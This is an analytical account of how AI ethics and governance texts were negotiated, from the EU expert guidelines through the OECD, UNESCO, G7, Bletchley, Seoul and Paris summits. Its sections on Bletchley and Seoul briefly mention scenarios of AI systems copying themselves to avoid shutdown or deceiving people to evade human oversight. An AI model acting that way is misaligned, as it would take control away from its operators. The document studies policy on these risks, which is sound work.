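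In the draft, the members called this section "highly controversial" and asked the public for help, but the commenters were as divided as they were. Smuha reports that the group was still arguing in the last hour of its last meeting. By her account, most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. Better estimates of harm are unlikely to resolve this disagreement, since people who think a machine is impossible will not worry about the damage it could do. Metzinger himself conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely, but thought this was no reason to ignore them.

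Klöver and Fanta reported that Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in, but quoted neither and did not identify their source. The threat is therefore less well established than the dispute.

They also wrote that the section "disappeared completely", which is an overstatement, because the final guidelines still have a short paragraph on longer-term concerns. A footnote lists AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence as examples that some people take seriously and many others consider unrealistic. The explanations of how such systems could cause harm are gone. As with the Asilomar principle on capability, everyone could accept only a statement that they disagreed. The EU footnote is slightly more informative because the words "some" and "many" suggest which side was larger.

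The critics' account fits Smuha's claim about stakeholder groups. Metzinger, Floridi and Dignum were all academics, so the reported conflict was among academics rather than between industry and its opponents. This is fairly strong support for her claim because it comes from an article that otherwise blames companies.

People worried about advanced AI also had access to the drafting. Jaan Tallinn, a sponsor of the Asilomar conference, was a member of the group, and CSER, the Cambridge centre he co-founded, reported that two of its researchers advised it. In a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) recalls helping Metzinger prepare passages towards the end of the work, none of which made it into the final version.

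Metzinger could also have threatened to leave, or at least refused to sign. Such a threat is most effective from someone who would rather have no document than a bad one, and he apparently thought a bad document was better than none. In a newspaper article that April, he called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on their subject. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces extracts in which he also called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". A dissenting opinion would have put these objections on the official record.

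### The ethics-washing argument

Metzinger's article also accused industry of using ethical debates "to buy time", in a passage that Häggström quotes. Others had made similar charges before. For the term "ethics washing", Smuha cites Wagner, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, an essay from 2018. Metzinger's version can be put as four premises:

1. Binding rules would cost AI companies more than voluntary ones.
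2. Lawmakers hold back while an ethical debate continues, so a longer debate means later laws.
3. Companies had enough influence over the debate to prolong it or to weaken what came out of it.
4. They used this influence in order to delay or prevent regulation.

If all four claims are true, the guidelines were partly a means of avoiding legislation. The first is plausible, and Pachl reported that DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws. The group's composition and the loss of the red lines give some support to the third. The fourth is about motives, and these accounts contain no direct evidence of them, only inferences from what companies stood to gain.

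The second premise is the easiest to check, at least in part. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late, and they argued that this gave companies extra time. The December draft gave May 2019 as the due date for the policy recommendations, and the group published them on 26 June, so the visible delay was only a few weeks. That delay also has an innocent explanation, since the Commission had asked a very large group for two reports in about a year. But the premise depends mainly on when the Commission would have proposed a law if it had never ordered any guidelines, and the members could not know that.

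Metzinger also charged that the talk of trustworthy AI was really about "developing future markets". The group had said nearly as much in its December draft, where it hoped to use ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI" and help Europe compete. Metzinger did not object to this aim in principle. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, he called the basic European idea exactly right, because customers who distrusted American and Chinese technology might prefer an ethical alternative. The commercial motive does not by itself prove ethics washing, since people can want to sell trustworthy products and also want laws that define them.

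He also thought the word "trustworthy" was nonsense when applied to machines, since only people can deserve trust. The group answered a similar objection from the consultation by adding a paragraph to the final text explaining that they meant the whole system, including the people who develop and use the AI.

Smuha first answered the ethics-washing charge by citing the guidelines, in which the group stated that it did not intend them to replace or discourage regulation. The December draft already included this statement, so it was not a late concession to critics, though such a disclaimer is easy to write. She then pointed out that the Commission, not the group, had decided that the guidelines would be voluntary. That is a fair defence of the experts, but it leaves the Commission open to the same charge. Metzinger had told Klöver and Fanta that politicians, too, sometimes put on ethical debates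 as a substitute for regulation.

Her best evidence is the second report, which contains 33 recommendations by the European Commission's count. According to Smuha, the group called for exploring binding rules on the critical concerns from the guidelines. It also wanted the EU to consider requiring traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over the red lines, were jointly responsible for drafting the report. A group in which industry held up to half the seats thus put regulation on the Commission's agenda within three months of publishing its voluntary guidelines.

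This makes it hard to argue that the group as a whole was trying to prevent legislation. It could still have been trying to delay it, because "explore" and "consider" commit nobody to a date or a particular rule. In a published response to Smuha's article, Molavi (2019) still questioned the group's diversity and argued that the next step had to be effective red lines backed by law enforcement.

Access Now took a position between the two camps. It objected to the group's composition and warned that too much attention to ethics could distract from enforceable law. But it also expected the guidelines to make legislation easier, because the group had based the guidelines' principles on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already law.

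In the summer of 2019, Smuha mentioned that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. In February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, which set out policy options for discussion. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the group reported disappointment among many members and accused the Commission of failing to listen to its own experts. The EU eventually passed a binding law, the AI Act, so the guidelines did not permanently replace regulation. It remains unclear whether the law would have come sooner, or been stricter, without them.

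## The OECD and UNESCO texts: what the negotiating records show

The European Commission's experts wrote the final text of their guidelines. Experts also drafted principles for the OECD and UNESCO, but governments then took over the drafts and could change any sentence. UNESCO's rapporteur named states that objected to particular sentences, whereas the OECD's official history lists meetings and dates but no disagreements. The best clues to the bargaining at the OECD are therefore participants' accounts and differences between versions of the text.

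### The OECD's expert group

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, made up of government delegates, agreed to form the group. According to the OECD, the members met in Paris in September and November, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai in February. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), written for a successor network, describes it as an informal group that did "foundational work" on a proposal.

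National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated most of the experts. A "handful" more came by invitation, according to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report on the first meeting by the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD. The handful grew to 13 of the 55 names on the OECD's final membership list:

| Delegation or group | Members |
|---|---|
| 23 countries | 31 |
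| European Commission | 2 |
| Business advisory committee | 4 |
| Civil society advisory council | 2 |
| Trade union advisory committee | 2 |
| Technical community | 1 |
| Invited experts | 13 |

Countries and the European Commission held 33 of the 55 seats, or 60%. Not all of those members were officials, since Japan sent two professors and New Zealand sent a university lecturer. Five of the invited experts worked for companies or AI laboratories, including DeepMind and OpenAI. They brought the industry total to nine, or 16% of the group, compared with 44% of the Commission's group of 52.

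The experts' draft and the governments' text were less distinct at the OECD than those labels suggest, because government officials sat in the expert group. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group and the committee that received its work. The United States had three officials in the group, from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation. Such members could warn their colleagues early about wording their governments would refuse, and a sentence dropped for that reason would not appear as a government amendment.

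The group also had members from Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which did not belong to the OECD. Taking part did not commit these countries to the result, and none of them was among the original adherents.

### What unions and civil society wanted

TUAC had two seats and published its demands after the first meeting. It complained that many policy proposals "start and end with education and training" and ignored collective bargaining and funds to help workers through the transition. It also wanted humans to stay in command, people to have a right to an explanation, and developers to face compulsory testing.

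Under the adopted Recommendation, governments should work towards a "fair transition", partly through "social dialogue", meaning talks between unions, employers and governments. TUAC welcomed both phrases in *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a "fair transition"*. The examples of government action begin with training, followed by support for displaced workers and access to new opportunities. The passage does not mention collective bargaining or a fund. The right to an explanation became a call for AI developers and operators to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", so that people affected by a decision can understand and challenge it.

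The overlap between TUAC's demands and the text suggests that the unions had some influence. The labour provisions may also have come from Germany's member of the group, who was from the country's Ministry for Labour and Social Affairs.

Marc Rotenberg held a civil society seat and was president of EPIC, a US privacy organisation. EPIC (2018) reported that he urged OECD members in Paris to endorse the Universal Guidelines for AI, which more than 200 experts and 50 non-governmental organisations had already endorsed. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the guidelines as 12 principles meant for policymakers around the world. The OECD Recommendation does not name them and refers only to "important work" in other governmental and non-governmental forums.

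Civil society groups nevertheless described the outcome as a success. EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* credits these groups with "a key role". Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, an invited expert, also attended the committee's meetings, so some outsiders were still present after the expert group had finished. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (Dixon, 2019), she called the text strong and thanked the officials by name. Neither account identifies a sentence that civil society succeeded or failed in securing. Both organisations had worked on the text and had reasons to praise it.

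### From a description of AI to a legal definition

According to the OECD, the expert group's final paper covered the scope of the principles, a common understanding of what an AI system is, and the stages of its life. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which employed two of the experts, says the OECD "reviewed" and "developed" the group's proposals. These verbs could mean anything from light editing to a complete rewrite.

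Changes to the definition of an AI system are easier to follow. The experts had produced a description in 2018, which the organisation sets out in OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*. It differs from the adopted definition on three points:

| Point | Experts' description, 2018 | Adopted definition, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of objectives" | "a given set of human-defined objectives" |
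| How the system works | Sensors collect data, "operational logic" interprets it, and actuators change the environment | Not described |
| The role of people | People can act as the sensors or the actuators | People define the objectives |

Both versions list predictions, recommendations and decisions as the outputs. The OECD illustrates the experts' description with a credit-scoring system. A machine supplies data about the borrower, people supply rules, and the system recommends a score that helps a lender approve or deny a loan. Under the adopted definition, the source of the data and rules no longer matters. The system qualifies because it is a machine that makes a recommendation towards an objective set by people.

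Leaving out how AI systems work internally made the definition shorter and less likely to become outdated. Adding "human-defined" made it narrower, at least on a literal reading, because some systems pursue objectives that nobody wrote down, such as a goal learned from training data.

It isn't certain that governments made these changes. The experts met twice more after 2018 and may have shortened the description themselves. *The governance of artificial intelligence*, by Goos and Savona, quotes a longer definition from "OECD 2019", under which a system perceives its environment, turns its perceptions into models and uses the models to formulate options. The Recommendation doesn't contain that wording, but it does contain the definition's last sentence, on "varying levels of autonomy". The longer definition could be an intermediate draft or a fuller explanation from another OECD publication.

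The committee approved the final draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, about a month after the experts' last meeting. Dixon put the approval at about 4 pm on the second day. Governments had little time to renegotiate the text from scratch, which fits the idea that officials in the expert group had already done much of the bargaining.

The Recommendation contains little that a company could not claim to be doing already. Four of the five principles for AI developers and operators include the qualifier "consistent with the state of art". A company that cannot explain its system's decisions could reply that no other company can either. The qualifier can also make the duties stricter as techniques improve, but the Recommendation does not specify who decides what the state of the art is.

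### Forty-two countries, then the G20

All 36 OECD members adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. Six other countries joined them, which *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) lists as Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) noted that the United States had signed but that China and some EU countries, such as Bulgaria and Croatia, had not.

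The ministers at that meeting agreed on little else of substance. TUAC (2019) reported that the annual gathering ended without a comprehensive statement for the third time in a row. The chair had to issue an informal summary that referred to a "prevailing majority" of members. Ministers did agree on a short declaration listing texts that officials had prepared beforehand, including the AI Recommendation. The early preparation probably helped, as did the content, since a government that disagreed with its partners about trade or climate gave up nothing by agreeing that AI should be robust and fair.

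In June the G20's ministers for trade and the digital economy agreed on AI principles drawn from the OECD's, and the G20 leaders "welcomed" them at their summit in Osaka. This brought in six G20 governments that had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

China supported only the G20 version, and at the end of 2023 it had still not adhered to the Recommendation. The OECD has also come to describe the G20's action in stronger terms. The background notes to the 2019 text use the leaders' verb, "welcomed", but in its five-year review the OECD (2024) wrote that leaders had "endorsed" the principles.

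By December 2023, Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had joined the adherents, bringing the total to 46. Russia and the United Arab Emirates had helped prepare the principles but still had not joined.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The Council changed the definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023. Besides replacing "real" with "physical" environments, the OECD gave four aims for the change:

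- to make clear that a system's objectives may be explicit or implicit;
- to stress the role of input, which people or machines may provide;
- to include systems that produce "content", such as text or images;
- to allow for systems that keep changing after someone has put them into use.

The first two aims partly undid the changes of 2019. The new definition dropped "human-defined" and restored the input from people or machines that the experts had described in 2018. The third aim responded to products that had spread since 2019. The old wording covered predictions, recommendations and decisions, but a chatbot's output is often none of these in the ordinary sense. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the new definition.

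Six months later governments revised the principles themselves. The OECD's five-year review, dated 24 April 2024, found them "fit for purpose overall" but proposed updates on disinformation, misuse, transparency, ways to deal with harmful behaviour by a system, and responsible business conduct. Ministers met on 2 and 3 May. The review influenced some small points of wording in the revision. For example, it recommended that the definition of AI knowledge include how to manage risks, and the OECD added the words "including managing risks". The second principle, formerly headed "Human-centred values and fairness", now appears on the OECD's website as "Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy".

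To monitor its Recommendation, the OECD asks national contacts twice a year to report their AI policies. By January 2024 its database listed 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The Recommendation therefore led to a lasting reporting procedure, but the database is much weaker evidence that governments changed their plans, because they choose what to report. Most national strategies matched the principle on investing in AI research, but governments had an economic reason to make that investment anyway.

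### How UNESCO's draft reached the governments

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, asked in November 2019 for a recommendation on the ethics of AI. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They worked online because of the pandemic and produced the organisation's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) in about six weeks.

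A public consultation then ran from June to August. It is usually said to have drawn more than 50,000 comments, although the rapporteur's report on the negotiations has no count. The experts revised their draft, and UNESCO sent it to governments in September. Forty-eight member states and two observers replied in writing. UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working the replies into the text, which gave them some discretion over what delegates would see as the starting point.

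The experts copied the OECD's statement that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" word for word into their first version, and cited the OECD Recommendation in its preamble. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the version that governments approved, shows little trace of the OECD. It changes "levels" to "degrees", and its preamble refers only to "existing national policies, other frameworks and initiatives". Delegates wanted to avoid long lists that would soon be incomplete, so they moved the names of the other frameworks to an annex of the meeting report.

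Governments began negotiating the UNESCO text on 26 April 2021. The main record is UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), by Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia. About 300 people took part in the two formal sessions, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. After the first five days, delegates had dealt with only about 25 of the 141 paragraphs, and some of those still had wording in brackets, which usually means states have not agreed on it.

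The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, therefore arranged informal consultations before the second session in June. Over three weeks, 130 experts from 70 countries met on 12 days for a total of more than 40 hours. They went through most of the remaining text and more than 300 amendments, an average of about eight minutes per amendment. Some paragraphs took many hours, so most amendments must have received far less.

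### Al Mulla's rule on amendments

At the first session, Al Mulla proposed a rule on which amendments delegates would discuss, and all the member states accepted it. An amendment had to be very important to the country proposing it, concern the substance of the text, and preserve "the effectiveness of this non-binding instrument". It could not reopen a point that delegates had already debated, raise one that the text might address elsewhere, or merely improve the style.

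In practice, an amendment went through these steps:

1. UNESCO circulated the draft on 17 May with the amendments from the first session that met the rule. States could add others, and a complete list went out on 31 May.
2. In the consultations, the state explained its amendment. If nobody supported it, the state usually withdrew it or stopped insisting.
3. The June session approved the results paragraph by paragraph. A state could reopen an issue, but only with an amendment that it had already submitted.
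4. A state that was still unhappy could ask the rapporteur to record its view.

The rule favoured the existing draft, because states that disliked a sentence had to find allies before a deadline to change it. The condition about effectiveness also gave delegates a reason to reject proposals that would weaken the text. When Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to mention domestic law, the other delegates cited an earlier understanding not to weaken the Recommendation.

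Al Mulla also did not put late amendments up for discussion. Iran submitted one after the deadline, asking that the preamble cite a 2005 UN agreement on the information society, and Russia brought new amendments on impact assessment to the June session.

Geingos credited the rule with much of the progress. She also pointed out that largely the same people attended the consultations and the formal session, so they had little reason to repeat their arguments. Both explanations are plausible, but she and Al Mulla were officers of the same meeting, and an outside observer might have been more critical. Geingos writes more than once that a proposal was "rejected by consensus" even though the state behind it still wanted it. This can only mean that the state chose not to block the meeting. A recorded objection gave its delegates something to show their government in return for letting the text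 pass.

### Wording that changed

Comparing the experts' first version with the approved text, and checking both against the rapporteur's report, shows what some of the arguments achieved:

| Subject | Experts' version, May 2020 | Approved text, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "barriers of rights to information" | "barriers to access to information" |
| What ethical values do | "powerfully shape" policy and legal norms | "help develop and implement rights-based" policy and legal norms |
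| What ethical standards do | help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms" | help in "developing AI-related norms" |
| What states should do | "apply the provisions" | "apply on a voluntary basis the provisions" |

The dispute about information was over which human rights exist. If access to information is a right, a person who is refused it has a claim against somebody, whereas barriers to access are only a problem for governments to reduce. Some states, which Geingos does not name, wanted to keep to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The delegates agreed to stop calling access to information a right. They also agreed to stop saying that people have a right to be told when an algorithm is processing their data.

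The text still described privacy as a right. The United Kingdom and Singapore accepted this but asked Geingos to record that they would have preferred the Universal Declaration's wording, which protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy. That wording may be narrower, since a government can argue that a particular intrusion is lawful and therefore not arbitrary.

Some states also feared that ethics might displace law. They wanted human rights law to take precedence, with ethical principles as guidance for fast-moving technology. The expert group's chair assured them that the group had never intended to replace law. Commenters on the European Commission's draft had raised a similar worry, and the EU group had also changed its text in response.

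The change from "harmonizing" to "developing" norms came from states that saw no international mandate to harmonise AI law and thought a variety of laws might be useful. Russia considered even the new wording premature and recorded a reservation.

Russia got the words "on a voluntary basis" added. Several states thought them unnecessary in a non-binding text but accepted them. When delegates then discussed how firmly to address business enterprises, they decided not to weaken the paragraph much, partly because Russia's wording in the preceding paragraph already described the Recommendation as voluntary. Russia recorded a reservation on this paragraph too.

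Iran obtained several partial concessions. It wanted the UNESCO text to condemn unilateral coercive measures (sanctions that states impose without the United Nations). Most delegates thought this was outside UNESCO's mandate, but they added "including through multilateralism" to a sentence on global cooperation. They also gave the UN Charter its own line in the preamble after Iran repeatedly pressed for it, and cited the 1986 declaration on the right to development, which Iran and others considered important for poorer countries.

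The record is less clear about how sexual orientation came to be left out of the text. The experts' first version said that a person's dignity did not depend on characteristics such as "gender and sexual orientation". The list of grounds in the approved text includes gender, age, religion and disability and ends with "any other grounds", but omits sexual orientation. Delegates argued over that list in the first session, and the plenary rejected a working group's version that states later accepted. Geingos does not record which grounds they disagreed about or who took which side. The experts might have removed sexual orientation when they revised their draft in 2020, before any government had negotiated over it.

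### Wording that survived objections

Other disputes left the draft almost unchanged.

One paragraph referred both to "the precedence of human rights" and to "local customs and religious traditions". Iran and Russia wanted to delete the reference to human rights. Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and traditions, so it apparently was not trying to put custom above human rights and may have preferred to leave the question out. The other delegates considered the paragraph a delicate compromise and kept both references.

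Russia objected to the term "gender diversity" in the UNESCO text and suggested replacing it with "gender equality" or adding "boys and men". The original wording had strong support, and Russia recorded its concern that not all countries recognise gender diversity as a concept. The term appears in a chapter with several measures for women and girls, from support for entrepreneurs to participation in research. *The Gender Code* (2025) finds that UNESCO put gender at the forefront of AI policy in a way the OECD and G20 did not. The OECD's principles mention gender only once, in a list of inequalities to reduce.

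Delegates kept a reference to protecting whistleblowers because some countries might treat them as a threat. Russia and Iran answered that they had no legal category for whistleblowers, so the provision would be meaningless there. This is an unusually frank admission that a state could adopt a provision without expecting to act on it.

The draft stated that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". Legal personality would let a system own property or be liable for damage, as a company can. Supporters of the draft wording wanted people to remain responsible. Japan, which did not ask for legal personality, said there was no international consensus and that governments should not rule out a discussion they might need later.

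Under the draft, transparency might require sharing code or datasets where there was a serious threat to human rights. Singapore warned that this could harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity unless the text specified who would receive the code or data. The sentence stayed in the text, but Singapore had identified a real gap, since a company could not comply without knowing whether to send its code to a regulator, a court or the public.

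UNESCO planned an ethical impact assessment for AI systems and a method for assessing whether a country is ready to use AI ethically. Russia wanted UNESCO to offer both only "upon request". It argued that evaluating states was not UNESCO's job and that a long section on monitoring was premature. Many states disagreed. A UNESCO official replied that the organisation would support governments rather than police them, and delegates pointed out that they had already limited the work to "interested Member States". Russia formally reserved its position. UNESCO has since carried out readiness assessments with governments that wanted them.

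### Who went on record

Geingos recorded the separate views of seven states on 16 points. Russia, Iran or both spoke on 12 of those points. The other five states were Singapore, the United Kingdom, Japan, Poland and Morocco. Poland and Morocco both said that international law should comply with constitutions rather than "constitutional practice".

Geingos used the words "reservation" and "reserved" only for Russia. The other states expressed concerns, preferences or comments. None of these statements changed the text.

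The list of objectors gives a skewed picture of the negotiation. Geingos mostly named states that had failed to get what they wanted and asked her to record this. When a group of states succeeded in weakening a passage, she usually called them "some Member States". The governments that secured the removal of access to information from the list of rights remain anonymous, though they may have affected the Recommendation more than Russia did with most of its objections. China does not appear in the report. It may have been satisfied with the text or seen no use in recording an objection.

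The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and attended only as an observer. Observers could speak, as an association of university professors did to ask for more support for teachers, but they could not block consensus. So although the United States, where most of the largest AI companies are based, adopted the OECD text, it had no say over the adoption of UNESCO's. China belonged to UNESCO but not to the OECD.

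The meeting approved the draft on 25 June 2021. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), all 193 member states adopted it on 24 November. Ninety-one of them had sent nobody to the negotiating sessions. Some presumably trusted the result or lacked the staff to take part. Their agreement made the Recommendation nearly universal, but is weak evidence that they had considered what any particular paragraph would require of them.

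## Summit declarations and company commitments, 2023 to 2026

Governments negotiated the UNESCO Recommendation in formal sessions while a rapporteur took notes. Leaders attend a summit for only a day or two, so officials have to settle nearly all of its declaration beforehand.

### From the host's draft to the signing list

The host's officials write a draft and send it to the governments they hope will sign. Each government replies privately, in writing or in a bilateral meeting, and the host decides which changes to accept. After one or more revisions, the host offers the text for signature. No government has a formal veto, but any of them can threaten not to sign, and the host must then give up either the disputed phrase or that government's signature.

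This threat works best for countries whose absence would be embarrassing, such as the United States or China, because a declaration on AI looks incomplete without them. A host can go ahead without a small state. Outsiders rarely learn who asked for what, because summit hosts do not usually publish anything like the UNESCO rapporteur's report.

The Paris Call of November 2026 illustrates how much of a declaration is drafted before the participants meet. Its signatories declared that "today's discussions" had revealed three areas of consensus, and the Élysée published the full text at 8:35 that evening. The participants can hardly have written several pages on evaluation, liability and incident reporting in the hours between, so most of the wording probably existed before the discussions.

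Governments can sign a declaration after its text is final. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the Élysée said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, according to Reuters (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill). This gives hesitant governments more time, but those that sign late have to accept wording that others agreed.

### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 governments and the European Union took about five months to produce their code of conduct for AI developers. Their leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, named after the Japanese city where they met, in May 2023. Ministers agreed on an outline in September, drawing on analysis from the OECD, and the European Commission ran a one-week public survey on the draft principles in October. The leaders released the principles and the code on 30 October.

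The G7 code has 11 points. Under it, developers should test advanced systems before and after release, with some of the testing done by independent outsiders, and share information about incidents. They should consider risks that include help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Seven American companies had already promised the White House in July that they would examine both risks, so the G7 was partly writing down what the leading developers had accepted.

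Companies did not sign the G7 code, and the governments behind it had different plans for it. The EU was in the final months of negotiating its AI Act, and Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, described the code as a bridge to regulation. The United States was not close to passing a comparable law and relied mainly on voluntary promises. The G7 accommodated both approaches by letting each jurisdiction apply the principles in its own way.

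Under the G7 text, organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights. This resembles a red line, but the governments left "substantial" undefined, so in practice a developer would decide for itself whether its system posed such risks.

### Bletchley: how China came to sign

Two days after the G7 announcement, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It released the Bletchley Declaration that day with the endorsement of 28 countries, including China.

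Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had to defend China's invitation within his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw it, and he replied that a serious strategy for AI meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". Relations between the United States and China were poor, and the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of AI chips to China two weeks before the summit. This makes the warning that both governments endorsed more of an achievement than its wording suggests.

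The summit's schedule made it easier to include China. On the first day, about 100 guests from governments, companies, universities and civil society discussed the risks of frontier AI. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, argued at the opening that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that China might not join some sessions because they were for "like-minded countries".

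A smaller group reached the summit's most practical agreement. Ten governments, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed a statement that governments should have a role in testing new models for serious risks, before and after release. China, which had joined the summit's shared assessment of AI's risks, was not among the backers.

The declaration also required little of China. The signatories acknowledged that their approaches might differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. Two weeks earlier, China had stressed the interests of developing countries in its own AI governance initiative. Chinese diplomats may have asked for this language, but the British hosts could equally have included it to please many of the governments they had invited.

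### The complaints about who was missing

Shortly before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak to object to a "closed door event". The signatories included the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, Amnesty International and the Open Rights Group. They thought the agenda focused too much on remote catastrophes and too little on harms people were already suffering, such as losing a job or a loan because of an algorithm. They also objected that the companies building frontier AI were helping to shape the rules for it while the workers it affected were not.

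The criticism was fair about the unions but not about all of civil society. Britain invited the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, both of which study the present effects of AI on society. Attending did not let them sign the declaration or have a say in it, though, and the second day's meeting was much smaller. Computer Weekly later reported that critics had faulted both Bletchley and the later Seoul summit for not being inclusive enough.

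Governments also disagreed about the organisers' choice of subject. In a speech in London on the first day of the summit, Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, argued that AI's existing harms could also be existential for the people who suffered them. The declaration accommodated her view by listing fairness, bias, privacy and human rights as matters to address, but its agenda for future work concentrated on the risks of frontier AI.

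### What Bletchley left open about loss of control

The Bletchley signatories wrote that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They did not use the phrase "loss of control", which people worried about advanced AI often use to mean that a system acts against its operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop it.

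This description covers control failures ranging from a customer-service chatbot that ignores its instructions to a system that copies itself to other computers to avoid a shutdown. A government that found the second case absurd could sign with the first in mind. The signatories didn't estimate how likely either was. They attributed the risk to the fact that nobody fully understood the models' capabilities, which sceptics could also accept.

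The declaration left the consequences for developers equally open. It gave companies building unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not specify what test a model must pass or what a company should do with a model that fails. It left those questions to the next summit.

### Seoul: the companies' promises

South Korea and Britain held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. Of these, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments for companies went furthest. The first signatories were:

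- nine from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI;
- two each from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics) and the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute);
- one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu AI).

Four more, including the chipmaker Nvidia, joined later. Zhipu's signature is notable because the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

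Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, a deadline that several missed. The framework had to cover four steps:

1. Assess the risks of a model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them.
3. Explain how it would keep the risks below those thresholds.
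4. Describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme, the company would not develop or release the model at all.

In the fourth step of this voluntary text, companies in direct competition publicly promised not to build certain models. Few passages in the earlier statements are as specific about what a developer must give up.

### Who would decide what was intolerable

The two host governments published the commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul, but the idea of a safety framework came partly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had their own. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and suggested what these might contain.

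Each company had to define "intolerable", the most important term in the commitments, for itself. The commitments set no numerical threshold, and the signatories did not agree on a common list of dangers. One company could set its threshold at a model that gives a biology student useful help with a weapon, while another could set it at a model that lets somebody with no training finish one. Both could then keep their commitments even if the first judged a model intolerable and the second judged the same model ready for release.

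The commitments contain some checks on this freedom. Companies had to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. They were also supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate". But they could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and each company would itself assess whether its precautions had brought the risk back below the threshold.

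This flexibility was defensible because researchers in 2024 lacked reliable methods for measuring most of these risks, and a common threshold might have been too lax, or strict in the wrong place. Competing frameworks could at least show which approaches worked. The companies were also supposed to align their thresholds with any relevant international agreements, so governments could have tightened the system later by negotiating such agreements.

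In Seoul, ministers from twenty-seven governments and the EU agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would become severe without adequate safeguards. They were also more concrete about control than the Bletchley signatories, mentioning models that might "evade human oversight" by deceiving people or by copying themselves without permission. Britain announced that the countries would develop their proposals on thresholds before the summit in France.

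### Paris 2025: two refusals for different reasons

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes the new name as a shift from an exclusive focus on safety towards getting people and businesses to adopt AI. The final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, dealt with access, jobs, energy use and market concentration, but contained no thresholds. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, without committing anyone to anything.

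The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes at least 58 countries, among them China, India, Japan and most of the EU. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

The American position must be inferred mainly from Vice-President JD Vance's speech to the summit. He said that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He wanted pro-growth policies to take priority over safety. Computer Weekly reported that he also attacked cooperation with China and foreign rules that threatened American companies.

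Most of these complaints do not fit the text very well, because the Paris statement regulated nothing. China's signature may have been one obstacle, and the passage about avoiding market concentration may have been another, since American companies hold most of the market. It is also possible that the administration objected to the whole exercise and would have refused almost any wording.

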